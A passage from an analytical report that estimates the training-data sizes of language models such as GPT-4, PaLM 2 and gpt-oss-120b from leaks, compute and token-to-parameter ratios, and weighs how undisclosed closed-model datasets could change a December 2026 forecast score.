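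For GPT-4, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, with two passes over the text and four over the code. Epoch AI's entry is 4.9 trillion. Halving 13 trillion to allow for the two passes, then multiplying by 0.75 to convert tokens to words, gives 4.9 trillion words, so this entry too appears to be the leaked figure in different units. The scoring rule for disclosed models counts training tokens, so the comparable number is 13 trillion.

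If SemiAnalysis was right, GPT-4 was trained on nearly nine times as many tokens as the largest count published by March 2023, which was 1.5 trillion for Google's ST-MoE. By that estimate, open developers did not pass GPT-4 until Llama 3, 13 months later. PaLM 2's leaked count was 2.4 times the disclosed record. Both undisclosed datasets were larger than the largest disclosed one, but two leaks are weak evidence for a general rule.

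### Estimates from compute and an assumed ratio

If a dataset's size hasn't leaked, outsiders can infer it from an estimate of training compute and an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated 13 trillion tokens from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the Chinchilla ratio.

The paper's estimate equals the leaked token count for GPT-4, but largely by luck, because its higher compute figure and lower token ratio offset each other. With Epoch AI's own compute estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same method gives 8.4 trillion tokens. The paper assumes 20 tokens per active parameter, while the leak implies about 46.

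The table shows the method's results for three models whose size is known from a leak or can be estimated another way. All figures are in trillions.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Method with 20 tokens per parameter | Leak or other estimate | Epoch AI's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 | 13 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 | 13 to 160 | 150 |

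For the two models from 2023, the method's estimates are within a factor of 1.6 of the leaked figures. Errors in the compute estimate have a limited effect because the token count depends on the square root of compute. The assumed ratio of tokens to parameters is a bigger problem. Developers stayed fairly close to 20 tokens per parameter in 2023 but have since used hundreds or thousands, which is why the method is so inaccurate for gpt-oss-120b.

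### The 150 trillion tokens of gpt-oss-120b

gpt-oss-120b matters more than its modest size suggests, because it is a rare case in which a leading closed developer released a model's weights. OpenAI's model card describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens", but it gives 5.1 billion active parameters. With an estimate of compute as well, no assumed ratio is necessary. Epoch AI lists 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and dividing by six times 5.1 billion gives 160 trillion tokens, close to the 150 trillion in its table. A dataset of that size, in August 2025, would have been about four times as large as the January line projected for that month.

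OpenAI didn't publish the compute either, only the chip time, which was 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100. Converting hours into FLOP requires guessing how much of the chip's capacity the training run used. Epoch AI's figure is roughly what one gets by assuming that OpenAI achieved a third of the H100's top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

DeepSeek-V3 provides a check on that assumption. DeepSeek trained it in 8-bit arithmetic on H800s, which have the H100's arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips, and reported 2.66 million hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, about half the rate Epoch AI used. At DeepSeek's rate, OpenAI's 2.1 million hours come to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 85 trillion tokens. Even this may be too high, because gpt-oss-120b does a seventh as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3, so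 the chips probably spent a larger part of their time moving data.

Reinforcement learning could inflate the estimate further. The calculation treats every operation as pretraining, so if half of the hours went to reinforcement learning, the estimate would fall from 85 trillion to about 42 trillion. The model card gives the hours in its section on pretraining, which is some evidence that they cover pretraining alone.

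The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gives reason to doubt that reading. It has 3.6 billion active parameters, so each token should take about 70% as much compute as in the larger model. OpenAI reports that training it took almost ten times fewer chip-hours. If those hours were all pretraining and the chips were equally efficient in both runs, OpenAI trained the larger model on more than six times as much text. That would be odd, because Meta, Xiaomi and DeepSeek all trained their smaller models on about as much text as their larger ones, or more.

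Perhaps OpenAI used the same text for both models and spent most of the larger model's hours on something else. In that case, the smaller model's hours imply a dataset of about 13 trillion tokens. The published facts are therefore compatible with anything from 13 trillion to 160 trillion tokens, depending on how efficient the run was and what the hours include. Epoch AI's entry is close to the top of that range.

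### How far hidden datasets could move the score

For the leading closed models, the number of active parameters is secret too, so estimates have to rely on compute and an assumed ratio.

The largest training run of 2026 probably used between 5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower figure is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. The upper figure is roughly what the largest run would reach if it used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the beginning of 2024 and grew fivefold a year, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. The AI Futures Project guesses that the largest run barely grew during 2025. If it used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of that year and then resumed fivefold annual growth, it would now use about 2 × 10²⁷, which is a middle estimate.

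xAI indicated at the launch of Grok 4 that it had used about as much of that compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That would leave 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining, which determines the token count. The table includes this case.

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Tokens at ratio 20 (trillions) | At ratio 100 | At ratio 400 | Ratio needed to pass 48 trillion | Ratio needed to reach 130 trillion |
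|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 29 | 65 | 129 | 55 | 410 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 | 91 | 183 | 28 | 200 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 82 | 183 | 365 | 7 | 51 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 | 289 | 577 | 3 | 20 |

At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated dataset size ranges from less than a third of the January line's 130 trillion tokens to well above 130 trillion, depending only on the ratio chosen. At 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the estimate reaches the line with a ratio of 51, which is only slightly higher than the 46 implied by the GPT-4 leak.

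The cost of serving customers is a reason to expect higher ratios of tokens to parameters. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and fewer tokens than the disclosed record of 48 trillion would have a model with at least 1.7 trillion active parameters. That is six times the leaked figure for GPT-4 and almost 17 times the figure for Kimi K3. Such a model would be very expensive to offer to hundreds of millions of people. A developer that used that much compute on a smaller model must have trained it on more than 48 trillion tokens. The largest training dataset of 2026 therefore probably belongs to a closed developer.

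The limited supply of text is a reason to expect smaller datasets. Microsoft AI had about 29 trillion distinct tokens after filtering, so training on 183 trillion would have required more than six passes over all of them. Microsoft excluded synthetic text and public datasets, and a company that uses them would have more text available. But the figures at the top of the table are still hard to believe, because a dataset of 577 trillion tokens would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of the effective stock of text, which already allows for repetition.

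The next table shows what various sizes for the largest dataset anywhere would do to the December 2026 score of the 2024 forecast.

| Largest dataset | Tokens (trillions) | Log error, January start | Log error, June start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed record, nothing larger hidden | 48 | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| gpt-oss-120b at DeepSeek's efficiency | 85 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ratio 400 | 183 | +0.15 | +0.31 |
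| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ratio 400 | 365 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

The error calculated from disclosed datasets is a lower bound, because hidden datasets can only raise it. The finding that the 2024 curve was too high in December 2026 therefore holds for disclosed datasets but may well be false for all datasets. The finding that the 2022 curve was too low is more secure, since a hidden dataset of 183 trillion tokens would increase that curve's log error from +0.33 to +0.91.

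A closed dataset could match the projected size and still contain much less human-written text than the forecast assumed, because OpenAI and Anthropic both report using synthetic text without disclosing its share.

### Who still publishes

OpenAI and Google set the early records for the largest disclosed training dataset, when they were also among the biggest spenders on training. From 2023, the records came from companies such as Meta, Databricks, Alibaba and Xiaomi. The series now tracks the developers who publish their dataset sizes rather than the frontier, and many of these developers have much less compute than the leading ones.

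Of the companies that stopped disclosing dataset sizes, Meta may have distorted the recent trend most. Its Llama 4 Scout set the overall record in April 2025 and is among the last Meta models with a published count. For its newer Muse Spark model, Meta selected the EU's top size band, according to Maynard. Alibaba, which set the text record, also in April 2025, has stopped publishing counts too. The disclosed record levelled off just after its two largest contributors stopped publishing, so some of the slowdown may reflect which developers still do.

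Developers who still publish dataset sizes are not far behind in what their models can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models held the top four places on a widely used index in September 2026 and open models the next four, and it puts the lag at about four months. If datasets lagged by the same amount, the largest undisclosed dataset would be only 1.3 times the size of the largest disclosed one, or 64 trillion tokens, about half the January line's value.

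A comparison of compute suggests a much wider gap. A closed developer using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining would use about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. At the same ratio of tokens to active parameters, the closed developer would train on 236 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion. Open developers evidently get good results from far less compute, partly through better methods and partly, perhaps, by training on the outputs of closed models. A small gap in capability is therefore weak evidence of a small gap in data. The only direct precedent is GPT-4's 13-month lead over the disclosed record, and a lead of that length today would account for nearly all of the December shortfall.

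The leading closed developers may also have slowed the growth of their datasets, as DeepSeek did. But because they started with larger datasets, they could still end up near the forecast with growth well below the projected 2.4 times a year. From the 13 trillion tokens reported for GPT-4 in March 2023, growth of 1.9 times a year is enough to reach 130 trillion by December 2026.
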